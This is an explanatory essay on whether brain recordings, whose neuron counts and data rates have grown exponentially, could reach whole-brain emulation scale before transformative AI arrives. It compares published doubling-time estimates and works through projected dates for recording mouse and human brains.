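# Neural data growth and machine learning compute growth: can brain recordings reach emulation scale before transformative AI?

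## What is being compared, and why the order matters

A whole brain emulation would be a computer model that reproduces a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. No one has yet built a biologically accurate one, even for a worm. To try, researchers need a map of which neurons (nerve cells) connect to which, and recordings of what those neurons do in a living animal. The number of neurons one experiment can record at once has been doubling for decades, and several authors have extended the trend to ask when it might reach the scale of a mouse or human brain.

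Companies build conventional AI systems such as ChatGPT by training them on huge collections of text and other human output. A common measure of this effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training compute has also grown exponentially, but neurons and arithmetic operations have no common unit, so we learn little by comparing the two growth curves directly. Instead, we have to compare the year when brain recordings become plentiful enough to build an emulation, or something close to one, with the year when conventional training produces transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution.

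### The safety motive

People have reasons to want brain emulations besides concern about AI. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) mentions scientists who hope to see how memory and perception arise from circuits, and clinicians who would like to try treatments on a model first. It also mentions the hope that an AI with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align with human values. Only this last hope puts brain emulation in a race with conventional AI.

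The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument that emulation is a relatively safe route to general intelligence in 2014. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) summarises his reasons. People could apply their long experience of reasoning about other people to an emulated person, and the emulation should start out with human motives and values. Outsiders should also see emulation coming and have time to prepare, because it is a brute-force method that needs enormous investment in recording and scanning equipment. Mineault and colleagues find flaws in each part of the argument. A mind that runs much faster than ours may be hard to reason about, human motives include aggression and a desire for power, and crude early emulations might help to build better ones, which would make progress sudden. They reply that an emulation need only be safer than the alternative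 routes to general intelligence, which is a much weaker requirement than being safe.

A second hope is to scale up trusted human thinking by copying a few reliable people and having the copies work during the years when AI is becoming dangerous. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, rejects both hopes. It estimates that a single emulation running at human speed would need about 20,000 top-end AI chips and cost about $40,000 an hour, compared with $200 for a senior professional. Fidelity is also a problem. Drugs and small genetic differences noticeably alter personality, so an emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might be like a drunk or insane person.

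Timing matters to both hopes. If a working emulation exists before transformative AI, its builders can offer it as a substitute, and governments have something to wait for. If it arrives several years later, it has to compete with AI systems that are cheaper and still improving, and people will already have made most of the decisions about how to control them. An emulation that arrives soon after transformative AI might still help, especially if countries have agreed to pause AI development in the meantime. The memo's most favourable case for emulation is of this kind.

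The summary of Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), a meeting of about thirty researchers, shows how timing became the main concern in discussions of emulation. In earlier discussions, people had assumed that emulation was a long way off and that the timing of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, was very uncertain. Then many people began to expect AGI sooner, and some asked whether a concerted effort could make emulation arrive sooner too. The organisers wrote that this strategy can work only if AGI does not come extremely soon, extra effort can speed emulation up by a lot, and doing so does not create new dangers.

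The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* disputes the last of these conditions. It argues that any project nearing a full emulation will first produce partial ones, which model some of the mechanisms that make human brains capable but leave out the rest of the person. AI developers could use those mechanisms. On this view, solving anything between 5% and 95% of the problem makes matters worse, and only the complete solution makes them better. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, has milder doubts. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he recalls taking up the subject mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI, because he believed that models shaped directly by human brains might share human values. He says he is less certain of that now.

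The critics still agree with the advocates that the order matters. The net-harm essay grants that a true human emulation would be very helpful, and one of the memo's main objections is that emulation would arrive too late. But an early date would not by itself resolve the worries about cost, fidelity and partial results.

### Emulation, simulation and the rougher route

Zanichelli and colleagues take their two central definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches its target's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever internal process it uses. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics as its target.

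Their example is a large language model (a program that learns to predict text) trained on one person's diary. Such a model can learn the diarist's style and opinions well enough to write convincing new entries. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to work out the state of the brain that wrote it, and a great many different brains could have produced the same pages. The model is therefore a simulation, reliable on material like its training data but likely to fail elsewhere.

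The team counts a model as a minimal emulation only if it includes nearly all of the brain's neurons, an accurate connectome (the map of neurons and the synapses that connect them), a range of cell types, and activity on the timescale of real neural signals. A model could meet all of these conditions and still predict the animal badly.

Because those demands are so heavy, some researchers look to an easier target, the low-fidelity emulation. This is a model trained on a person's brain recordings and behaviour to act and think like them, without copying every neuron and synapse. *WBE and DRL*, an essay from 2018, proposed an intermediate approach in which an AI system learns to imitate brain scans and eye movements as well as human output. Mitelut, in *Lo-fi Approaches for Uploading*, suggests that low-fidelity emulation may be a nearer goal than recording every neuron of an animal during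 natural behaviour. Mineault and colleagues describe a similar approach, the embodied digital twin, in which a network learns to predict the next moment of brain activity and behaviour from the moments before, and is then given control of a virtual body.

One group at the Foresight workshop outlined how this might work for a mouse. They would film and record the animal throughout its life, infer an artificial neural network that accounts for its behaviour, and scan the connectome afterwards to check the network against the real brain. They would then test whether the model of a two-year-old mouse reacts to new tasks as the mouse does. The group estimated the cost at around $10 million.

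By the strict definitions, a low-fidelity emulation is a simulation. Its supporters hope that brain recordings narrow the possibilities much further than a diary does, so that a network forced to match both a person's behaviour and the neural activity behind it captures more of how that person actually thinks. Mineault and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and do not claim to have shown it. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* questions it because, when engineers use machine learning to fill gaps in brain data, training rewards whatever works, which may differ from what the human brain does. The result could pass for a person for thirty seconds and then drift as its inhuman way of learning took effect. A commenter on the essay adds that language models are already a kind of low-fidelity emulation of what people know. If so, the recordings have to supply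 something that text does not.

### What the recordings capture

A wiring map alone does not show how the neurons in it behave. Modellers use recordings from the living brain to help set the missing values, such as firing rates and connection strengths, and later to check whether the finished model matches the brain's activity. Methods such as functional MRI and EEG cover the whole brain but combine the signals of vast numbers of cells. Two families of invasive methods can distinguish single neurons.

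Electrophysiology records the electrical activity of neurons with electrodes. A neuron signals by firing spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second, and a fine metal contact placed close by picks up the change in voltage. Each contact that delivers a signal is a channel. A channel may carry spikes from several neurons, one or none, so a device's channel count is not the number of neurons it records. Software has to sort the spikes by shape to assign them to cells. The method's strength is timing, since it catches every spike of a well-placed neuron, but it records relatively few neurons. Neuropixels probes, slender silicon needles lined with contacts, typically record from a few hundred to a few thousand, all close to the needle's path.

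Optical imaging uses a microscope and molecules that glow when a cell is active. Most experiments track calcium, which flows into a neuron when it fires. Researchers give the neurons a protein that lights up when it binds calcium, then repeatedly measure each cell's brightness. A single experiment can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. But the glow rises and fades more slowly than the spike that caused it, and the microscope often measures each cell only 1 to 30 times a second, so researchers can't pick out individual spikes in many types of neuron. They also commonly have to hold the animal's head still. A newer variant, voltage imaging, uses molecules that respond to the electrical signal itself. Zanichelli and colleagues cite demonstrations approaching tens of thousands of neurons in larval zebrafish, fast enough to detect spikes but only for short periods.

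Recording a thousand neurons with electrodes yields a different amount of information than imaging a thousand under a microscope, but a projection that counts only neurons treats the two as equal.

### The arithmetic of a projection

Brain size is the simplest target to aim at. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of the report, give these counts for the five species they follow:

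| Species | Neurons (approximate) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 330 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 1.4 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 500 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1,200 |

Suppose that the number of neurons recorded at once keeps doubling at a steady pace. After one doubling time it is twice the present level, after two it is four times, and so on. The number of doublings still to come is the base-2 logarithm of the gap, and the wait follows:

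years to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present level)

As an invented example, suppose experiments today record 1,000 neurons, the target is 1 million, and the number recorded doubles every five years. The gap is a factor of 1,000, which is almost exactly ten doublings, so reaching the target would take 50 years.

If the target were really 10 million neurons, ten times higher, the wait would grow from 50 years to about 66, because a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings. A tenfold error in the present level would shift the date by the same amount. Smaller disagreements have little effect. For example, the full text of the 2025 report sets the threshold for a "whole brain" model at 90% of the neurons and the online summary sets it at 95%, a difference of less than a tenth of a doubling.

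An error in the doubling time matters more, because it multiplies the whole wait. In the example, the million-neuron recording is 100 years away if the true doubling time is ten years, and 25 years away if it is two and a half. The effect is larger for more distant targets. Going from 1,000 neurons to a human brain takes a little over 26 doublings, so each year added to the doubling time delays the date by about 26 years. Real estimates also vary widely. The doubling times that Mineault and colleagues estimate for electrodes and for imaging differ by a factor of about three.

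The choice of target still matters. At a five-year doubling time, 3.3 doublings take nearly 17 years, which is long enough to change which comes first if transformative AI is a decade or two away.

Every projection therefore needs a present level, a growth rate and a target, and authors have some freedom in choosing each. The present level can come from the best published experiment or a typical one, and can be measured in neurons, channels or samples per second. The growth rate comes from a line fitted to past experiments, and the formula works only if that trend continues without reaching a physical limit. The target depends on how much of a brain has to be recorded, which differs between a full emulation and a low-fidelity one.

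The remaining input, the arrival date of transformative AI, comes from AI forecasts and is not in the formula. Transformative AI is hard to define precisely, so forecasters ask about stand-ins such as AGI or the full automation of work, which may not arrive in the same year. Many forecasters also spread probabilities over a range of years, so comparing their forecasts with a projected year for brain recordings gives only a probability that the recordings will reach emulation scale first.

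## How fast the number of recorded neurons has grown

Many projections of when brain recordings will reach a given size take their growth rate from one short paper, *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011). In it, the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording counted how many neurons experimenters had recorded at once since the 1950s and found that the number had doubled about every seven years. Later analyses of similar data found doubling times of 3.6 to 6 years for electrodes and two years or less for optical imaging. Projected dates for recording a whole human brain can differ by most of a century depending on which of these figures is used.

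### Stevenson and Kording's trend line

Stevenson and Kording gathered 56 studies, beginning with single-electrode recordings in the 1950s and ending with the large electrode arrays of their own time. *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, an essay of February 2026, describes their method. They plotted the largest recordings of each period against the year on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height. Growth at a constant percentage rate makes a straight line on such a plot, and the studies lay close to one. The line has the form

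log₂ N = a + t / T

where N is the number of neurons recorded at once, t is the year, a sets the height of the line and T is the doubling time. The best fit was T = 7.4 ± 0.4 years, which means growth of just under 10% a year.

They compared this trend with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Neither trend is a law of nature. The number of recorded neurons grew because engineers learned to make finer electrodes, pack wires more densely, and capture and store more data. The trend will last only as long as such improvements continue.

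Stevenson and Kording were mainly interested in how larger recordings would affect data analysis. Methods that treat each neuron separately don't improve with larger recordings, but those that also model how neurons influence one another predict a neuron's spikes better as more of its neighbours are recorded. In the motor and visual cortex data they tested, prediction accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so each doubling added about the same amount. The growth rate mattered to them because it showed how soon modelling these interactions would become useful.

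They also forecast that, if the trend continued, experimenters would be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years, by 2026. Fifteen years is two doublings, so the forecast implies a starting level of about 250 neurons. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) gives the same figure for the capacity of electrode arrays at the time.

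Stevenson and Kording also considered the whole human brain, which they assumed has about 100 billion neurons. Reaching that number from 250 neurons would take between 28 and 29 doublings, or a little over 210 years at the rate they estimated. They accepted that this extrapolation sounds absurd, but pointed out that forecasts about computers once did too. They also listed reasons the trend might stop, including damage from pushing tissue aside, toxicity, the fading of fluorescent molecules under light, and the difficulty of sorting spikes. They never predicted a date for recording a human brain, although others have used their doubling time to do so.

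### How the forecast fared

The 15 years ended in 2026, and the forecast has held up well. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication underlying flexible sensorimotor* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, July 2026) describes a new version of the Neuropixels probe with 1,536 channels, four times as many as the standard model. The team put two of these probes into each of six mice and recorded 40 sessions while the animals licked at a moving water spout. They recorded an average of 1,139 neurons per session. When they used only as many channels as a standard probe has, the average fell to 285.

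Experimenters have reached similar numbers in monkeys by using more of the older probes. In *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (2025), a session with six probes yielded 1,012 neurons and another with seven yielded 783. The experimenters attribute these rather low yields to imperfect recording conditions. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), a physics review, describes recordings of about 1,000 cells as almost routine in many brain areas and species, and concludes that growth since 2011 has continued at essentially the same pace as before.

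This last conclusion depends on which recordings we compare. The 250 neurons of 2011 were close to the most that anyone could record, so we should compare them with today's largest recordings, not routine ones. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that electrode recordings went from a few hundred neurons in 2008 to several thousand in 2025. If we take those phrases to mean 300 and 5,000, the number doubled about every 4.2 years. By that measure, the largest recordings have grown considerably faster than Stevenson and Kording expected.

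In a mid-2010s MIT Technology Review article, Kording said that "everyone in neuroscience wants to see Stevenson's law die", because at its seven-year pace his generation would not live to see a recording of even part of a mouse brain. The record then was about 500 neurons, in monkeys. DARPA, the US defence research agency, was about to spend $60 million on devices meant to record a million neurons at once within four years. About ten years later, electrodes still record only thousands of neurons at once. Experimenters have reached a million only with calcium imaging, which the article excluded from both DARPA's goal and Stevenson's law because its timing is imprecise.

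Stevenson's lab still keeps a public list of electrode recordings, *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, with the data and the code for the plot, and invites readers to send in missing studies. The list starts around 1950, although the page dates the first simultaneous recording to an experiment on a frog nerve in 1929. The page still gives a doubling time of about seven years, but in nearly the same words as the 2011 paper, so this is not a new estimate. Stevenson had already shortened the figure to six years by 2021, according to the blog xcorr. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, still give about seven years for electrical recordings.

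### Why newer fits give shorter doubling times

In 2021, Patrick Mineault, the neuroscientist who writes the blog xcorr and later led the work on *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, refitted the trend using a larger collection of studies that Anne Urai and colleagues had just released. His results prompted Stevenson to redo the analysis, and Mineault and others fitted a still larger collection in 2024. The estimates compare as follows.

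| Fit | Method | Electrodes (years to double) | Imaging (years to double) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | Straight line, 1950s onwards | 7.4 | |
| Stevenson, update before 2021 | | 6 | |
| Mineault, 2021 | Constant growth | 4.5 | just under 2 |
| Mineault, 2021 | Accelerating growth | 3.6 (current rate) | |
| Stevenson, 2021 reanalysis | Several models | 4.5 to 5.6 | |
| Mineault and colleagues, 2024 | Straight line, 1990 onwards | 5.2 | 1.6 |

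Some of the difference between 7.4 and 4.5 years comes from how each model weights old and new studies. Stevenson and Kording fitted a line to the logarithm of the neuron count. In such a fit, if a study recorded twice as many neurons as the line predicts, the error is the same size whether the prediction was 5 neurons or 500. A study from 1960 therefore has as much influence on the line as one from 2020.

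Mineault used a Poisson model, a standard way to analyse counts. It assumes that a count with an average of N typically varies by about the square root of N, which is 32% for an average of 10 but only 3% for an average of 1,000. Because the model treats larger counts as more precise, it gives a 1,000-neuron study about 100 times the influence of a 10-neuron study on the fitted line. Nearly all the large studies are recent, so the line mostly follows the recent rate of growth, as Mineault explains in his post. If growth has sped up, this makes the estimated doubling time shorter.

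The straight-line fit uses the whole history, which makes it less sensitive to a few unusual experiments. The Poisson fit describes the present better if growth has changed, but its assumption about how much results vary is doubtful. The number of neurons in a recording depends on the probe, the brain area, the surgeon and the sorting software, so it varies by far more than 3%, and a Poisson model tends to give error margins that are too narrow. The imaging data were so scattered that Mineault had to switch to a model with a wider spread and set the amount of spread by hand. He warned that the resulting estimate, just under two years, could change a lot as more data came in.

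The 3.6-year figure comes from a double exponential, a curve in which the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. Mineault tried it after Matteo Carandini, another neuroscientist, had asked why progress should follow a straight line on a logarithmic plot, since some technologies speed up over time. The curve fitted the early decades better than the straight Poisson line had, and it put the current doubling time at 3.6 years, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 3.7. Extended forwards, it reaches an average of 1 million neurons per recording by 2045.

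Reaching 1 million neurons by 2045 depends on the doubling time continuing to fall. If electrodes could record 5,000 neurons in 2021, which is a generous estimate, they would reach 1 million in about 2049 at a constant doubling time of 3.6 years. If they could record only 1,000 in 2021, it would take until about 2057. Mineault noted that the projection does not account for limits on the technology or possible breakthroughs, either of which could change the date substantially.

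Later work has not supported the fastest estimates for electrodes. Stevenson's reanalysis gave a doubling time of 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on the statistical model. For the 2024 estimate, Mineault and colleagues used a language model to search all 44,000 neuroscience abstracts posted on the preprint server bioRxiv up to September 2024, and it picked out 513 papers likely to report large recordings. The language model then extracted neuron counts from the full texts, and Mineault checked them by hand. The team added papers from the earlier collections and dropped any paper if ten earlier ones had each recorded more neurons, which left 151. A straight-line fit to those published after 1990 gave doubling times of 5.2 ± 0.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 ± 0.2 years for imaging.

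The 5.2-year estimate seems the best guide to recent electrode growth. It draws on the most papers, leaves out the slow early decades and does not assume that progress will keep accelerating. Neuropixels probes have improved at a roughly similar rate. The first version, published in 2017, could record from 384 channels at once, and the 2026 version can record from 1,536, which is two doublings in nine years, or one every 4.5 years. The comparison is not fully independent, though, because nine of the ten largest electrode recordings in the 2024 collection used Neuropixels probes. The recent trend depends heavily on this one family of devices and could slow if its engineers ran into difficulties.

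Imaging has grown faster partly because it benefits from other industries. Mineault points to mobile phone cameras and fibre-optic communications, which have made good light sensors very cheap. Electrode makers have had less help from other industries. According to *Coming Soon*, a Simons Foundation article from about 2017, the large commercial chip factories had little interest in making a few chips for neuroscientists. The Neuropixels project started because four non-profit organisations put up $5.5 million in 2013 to have the probes designed and made at Imec, a smaller Belgian chip foundry.

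### Records, typical experiments and counting rules

All these fits follow the largest recordings, or something close to them. Mineault and colleagues used a rule to drop papers because the many ordinary experiments published each year would otherwise flatten the line. The fits therefore show what the best-equipped laboratories can do, and most laboratories record far fewer neurons. According to the Simons Foundation article, typical electrode systems for rodents in about 2017 recorded between one and a few tens of neurons, or 100 to 200 in the hippocampus, where electrodes can reach more. At that time, the graduate student Jason Chung was recording 350 to 400 neurons in a rat, after an 18-hour operation to implant more than 1,000 electrodes.

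A record set once, in one animal, shows that a recording of that size is possible, but not how soon laboratories could make such recordings in bulk. This matters particularly for low-fidelity emulation, which would need many hours of data and possibly many subjects.

A fitted line can also lie well below the records. Mineault and colleagues predict that by 2035 electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons will be common and imaging will reach 10 million. If these figures lie on the fitted lines, which double every 5.2 years for electrodes and every 1.6 years for imaging, then the 2024 values on those lines are about 2,300 and 85,000 neurons. The imaging record in 2024 was about 1 million, more than ten times higher. A projection that starts from the record but uses the line's growth rate will give too early a date if the record was an outlier.

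The imaging record may be a case of this. In 2021, Alipasha Vaziri's group at Rockefeller University published a recording of more than 1 million neurons at once across the mouse cortex, which Borthwick describes in *One Million Brain Cells and Counting*. With a doubling time of 1.6 to 2 years, the record should have reached 4 to 6 million by 2025, but Zanichelli and colleagues' report from that year still gave about 1 million as the highest number for mice. Records often come in jumps, so four flat years do not refute a trend that goes back to 1990, but they are a reason to doubt that the record will keep doubling every two years until imaging covers a whole brain. Mineault and colleagues themselves expect researchers to shift from recording more cells to getting cleaner signals as imaging approaches full coverage.

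The number of recorded neurons also depends heavily on which units experimenters count. For *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, published in 2025, 12 laboratories inserted Neuropixels probes 699 times into the brains of 139 mice. The spike-sorting software found 621,733 units, an average of 889 per insertion, but many of these combined spikes from several cells. After strict quality checks, the teams kept 75,708 well-isolated neurons, or 108 per insertion. The first count is eight times the second, a difference of three doublings, or 22 years of growth on Stevenson and Kording's line. Growth would look faster than it was if experimenters had gradually relaxed their standards over the decades, and slower if they had tightened them.

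Channel counts overstate the number of neurons recorded. Chung, using 1,024 electrodes, and Chang and colleagues, using 3,072 channels, both recorded a little more than one neuron for every three channels. A projection that assumes one neuron per channel therefore starts about one and a half doublings too high.

The physics review *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* points out that "recording from N neurons" came to mean different things as methods multiplied, so a plot of the maximum number against time leaves out much of what has changed. An array pressed against a piece of retina can record most of the output cells in a small patch, which lets researchers study a nearly complete local population. A probe pushed through a mouse's brain may record just as many cells, but they will be scattered across several regions, and most of their neighbours go unrecorded. The plot also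 leaves out how long each recording lasted.

### From present recordings to a whole brain

The best-known extrapolation for a mammal is in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021), by Urai, Doiron and colleagues. They added a decade of new studies to Stevenson and Kording's plot and found that the electrode trend had held, while the number of neurons recorded by imaging had grown faster. They noted that imaging records more neurons but has slower sampling, noisier signals or shallower depth. Extending the trends, they estimated that recording every neuron in a mouse brain may become possible between 20 and 100 years after they wrote.

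The formula from the previous section shows how the range can be so wide. Going from 5,000 neurons recorded with electrodes to the mouse brain's 70 million takes 13.8 doublings, or 102 years at Stevenson and Kording's pace. Going from the imaging record of 1 million neurons to 70 million takes only 6.1 doublings, so a doubling time of a little over three years would get there in two decades. The range mostly reflects the choice between electrodes and microscopes, so we cannot narrow it by measuring either trend more precisely.

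The same calculation for the human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, gives much longer waits. Recordings would need 16.4 more doublings starting from 1 million neurons, or 24 starting from 5,000. The 5,000 figure approximates the "several thousand" neurons that the largest electrode recordings now reach.

| Starting point | Doubling time (years) | Years to a whole mouse brain | Years to a whole human brain |
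|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, 5,000 neurons | 7.4 | 102 | 178 |
| | 5.2 | 72 | 125 |
| | 3.6 | 50 | 87 |
| Imaging, 1 million neurons | 7.4 | 45 | 121 |
| | 2 | 12 | 33 |
| | 1.6 | 10 | 26 |

For electrodes, even the fastest published growth rate puts a complete human recording in the 2110s, and the better-supported doubling time of 5.2 years puts it around 2150. The differences between published doubling times matter more than the error margins in the original papers. Stevenson and Kording's margin of ± 0.4 years moves the human date by about ten years either way, whereas replacing their doubling time with Mineault's 3.6 years brings it forward by 91 years. Only the imaging trend gives dates before 2060. If imaging slowed to the pace that Stevenson and Kording found for electrodes, a complete human recording would be 121 years away, because imaging's lead of more than seven doublings over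 electrodes would shorten the wait by only 57 years.

The early dates projected from imaging also start from an experiment that no one has done in people. The record of 1 million neurons comes from genetically modified mice, and it covers cells in the cortex that are close enough to the surface for light to reach. A human projection that starts from that number assumes that experimenters could already repeat the recording in a person. As Piore's article pointed out, regulators may be reluctant to let scientists genetically modify volunteers' brains so that they glow. Human brain tissue is also milky, and much thicker than a mouse's. The 33-year figure is better understood as the time needed to record 86 billion neurons if the mouse trend continued and the larger brain posed no new problems.

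The electrode figures for humans are too optimistic in the same way. The 5,000 neurons they start from were recorded in animal experiments, where researchers can insert several probes and need not keep the subject healthy for decades. According to the article Caltech republished, teams working with paralysed volunteers were recording 200 to 300 neurons at once in the mid-2010s. Starting from 300 neurons adds four doublings to the human projection, or 30 years at the original pace.

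One estimate gives much earlier dates, but its arithmetic is wrong. In a 2023 online forum discussion, the neurotechnology researcher Sumner Norman used Stevenson and Kording's doubling time of 7.4 years and optimistically assumed that 10,000 neurons could already be recorded at once. Norman rounded the mouse brain to 100 million neurons and the human brain to 100 billion, and expected complete recordings of a mouse brain by 2030 and a human brain by 2104.

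At that pace, going from 10,000 neurons to 100 million takes 13.3 doublings, or about 98 years, so Norman's date for the mouse should have been around 2121 instead of 2030. Going to 100 billion takes 23.3 doublings, or about 172 years, which puts the human date around 2195. Both of Norman's dates are 91 years too early. The 74-year gap between them is correct, because a human brain is a thousand times larger on these figures and so takes ten more doublings. The mistake is in the mouse date, since there is time for only one doubling between 2023 and 2030. Electrodes would have had to record about 50 million neurons at once by 2023 for that date to be right. The corrected dates strengthen Norman's argument that electrodes scale too slowly to reach a whole brain.

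## How much data the recordings yield, in animals and in people

A neuron count describes a recording at a single moment. It doesn't show how often the experimenters measured each cell, how long they kept recording, or how many animals or people they studied. All of these matter to anyone who wants to train a model on the data, because the size of a dataset is roughly

samples = neurons × samples per second × seconds of recording per subject × subjects

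Zanichelli and colleagues compared the main published recordings on measures like these and found that methods strong on one measure are usually weak on another. Imaging, for example, records more neurons but at lower speed, so neuron counts can rise quickly partly because experimenters measure each cell less often.

### Counting speed as well as neurons

Zanichelli and colleagues compare electrode and microscope recordings by their information rate. They calculate this by multiplying the number of neurons recorded at once by the number of times each neuron is measured per second, counting at most 200 measurements per second for each neuron.

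Without the cap, electrodes would have a large advantage that means little, because they typically measure voltage about 30,000 times a second so that software can sort the spikes. Modellers usually keep only a list of spike times afterwards, and 200 samples a second are enough to place each spike to within 5 milliseconds. The team chose 200 as a compromise between the speed of electrodes and the slower signals of calcium imaging.

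Chang and colleagues recorded 1,139 neurons in an average session, which yields about 228,000 samples a second. A microscope that measured each of 100,000 neurons twice a second would cover almost 90 times as many cells but collect slightly less data, at 200,000 samples a second.

The measure counts samples, not information in the strict sense. Many samples largely repeat others, because neighbouring neurons often fire together and a calcium sensor's glow changes little from one reading to the next. The results also depend on the cap. With a cap of 20 samples a second, a microscope sampling at that rate would score as well per neuron as an electrode, and imaging would be 3.3 doublings closer to a complete human recording. With a cap of 1,000, it would be 2.3 doublings further away.

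By this measure, the best recordings improved about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025. That is 6.6 doublings in 17 years, so the information rate doubled about every 2.6 years. The hundredfold figure is a round number. The doubling time would be 3.0 years if the true increase was 50-fold, and 2.2 years if it was 200-fold.

This growth is slower than Mineault and colleagues found for neuron counts in imaging, which doubled every 1.6 years, and faster than they found for electrodes, which took 5.2 years to double. The number of neurons recorded by imaging rose several hundredfold in the same 17 years, from a few thousand to about a million. The information rate probably rose less because microscopes that cover more cells spend less time measuring each one.

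### The distance to a whole brain

Measuring every neuron 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion samples a second for a human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, and 14 billion for a mouse brain. If experimenters can now record a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, they collect 20 million samples a second. The human target is 860,000 times higher, or just under 20 doublings. If the recording rate doubles every 2.6 years, that would take about 50 years, so a complete human recording would be possible around 2075 and a complete mouse recording around 2049.

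Extending the fastest trends in the number of neurons imaged gave waits of only 26 to 33 years for the human brain. Including sampling speed accounts for about two decades of the difference, because it lowers the growth rate and makes the target ten times harder to reach for a microscope running at 20 samples a second.

In the Asimov Press essay, Maximilian Schons uses a lower figure for today's recordings. The essay compares electrodes in the 1980s, which could sample about five cells 200 times a second, with today's imaging, which can record a million cells about 20 times a second. It rounds these rates to 10³ and 10⁶ samples a second, although a million times 20 is 2 × 10⁷. It also rounds the human target down from 17.2 trillion to 10¹². The rounding lowers today's figure and the human target by similar factors, so the gap between them is still about 20 doublings.

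The rounding matters much more for the growth rate. Schons concludes that data rates have risen 1,000-fold in 40 years, a doubling every four years. The unrounded figures give a 20,000-fold rise, or a doubling every 2.8 years, which is close to the rate in the full report. At four years per doubling, the wait for a human recording increases from 50 years to about 80.

The online summary by Zanichelli and colleagues also gives a slower rate, with the capacity to acquire data growing roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s, or doubling every 4.3 years. Over four decades, that is a factor of 625, so the summary may rely on the same rounded numbers as the essay. The slower rate may also reflect slower progress before 2008.

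There is still a good reason to start below 20 million samples a second. When Vaziri's group recorded a million neurons in 2021, the microscope measured each one only about twice a second, for a total of about 2 million samples a second. The group reached higher speeds by imaging fewer cells, so the 20 million figure combines the neuron count of one experiment with the speed of another. The table compares these starting points.

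| Assumed rate today (samples per second) | Years to a whole mouse brain, doubling every 2.6 years | Years to a whole human brain, doubling every 2.6 years | Years to a whole human brain, doubling every 4.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 24 | 50 | 85 |
| 2 million | 33 | 59 | 99 |
| 1 million | 35 | 62 | 104 |

Changing the growth rate moves the human date by 35 to 42 years, while changing the starting point moves it by about a decade at the faster growth rate. The 2.6-year figure seems the better guide to recent progress because it covers the period when Neuropixels probes and modern calcium imaging appeared, but it comes from one rounded comparison between two dates.

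A high enough information rate would not guarantee a complete recording either. Recording all of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* would take only 60,000 samples a second. Experimenters passed that rate in mice long ago, yet the best worm recordings cover about half the neurons, for a few minutes, in animals that cannot move. Recordings of freely crawling worms cover less than a third because, Schons explains, the head swings by nearly twice its own width every second and the body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. Larval zebrafish have come closest to full coverage, at about 80% of the brain, partly because they are transparent.

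Methods also transfer poorly between species. The rate achieved in a mouse's cortex shows how much data the equipment can collect under good conditions, but each new species presents its own problems.

### How long the recordings last

Most large recordings in animals last between a few minutes and a few hours. Zanichelli and colleagues found that, in every species they covered, recordings were at least two to three orders of magnitude shorter than a lifespan. The gap is wider for a typical session in a mammal. A mouse lives for about two years, or 17,500 hours, so a one-hour session covers less than a ten-thousandth of its life. A two-hour session covers about one part in 350,000 of the life of a person who lives 80 years, or 700,000 hours.

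No one knows yet how much of a life a recording would need to cover to train a model. But short sessions are a problem for low-fidelity emulation because they capture very little of an animal's normal behaviour. An animal held still under a microscope for an hour doesn't sleep, look for food or meet other animals, so a model trained on that session has no examples of the animal's brain activity during those behaviours.

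Implants in people last much longer. Casey Harrell, a participant in the BrainGate2 trial, has ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Four electrode arrays in his motor cortex let him speak and control a computer. He and Card, a researcher in the trial, report that he had used the system almost every day for nearly two years. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that he did so without researchers present and gives a figure of 3,800 hours, about 1/180 of an 80-year life.

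Such different recordings can be compared in neuron-hours, where one neuron-hour is one neuron recorded for one hour. If Harrell's implant recorded 250 neurons throughout, about as many as earlier implants in paralysed volunteers, 3,800 hours would yield about 950,000 neuron-hours. An imaging experiment with a million mouse neurons collects about as many in an hour. The two datasets would be useful for different things, since the implant follows a few cells through two years of conversation and work, while the imaging experiment briefly records a large part of the cortex.

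Neuron-hours don't account for sampling speed, so the measure favours imaging. It also counts an hour from a new subject the same as another hour from the same one. This suits researchers who want a general model of how brains work, and Schons expects the first emulations to be generic because builders will have to combine data from many individuals. But someone trying to copy a particular person can't make up for missing hours by recording other people.

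### Pooled datasets

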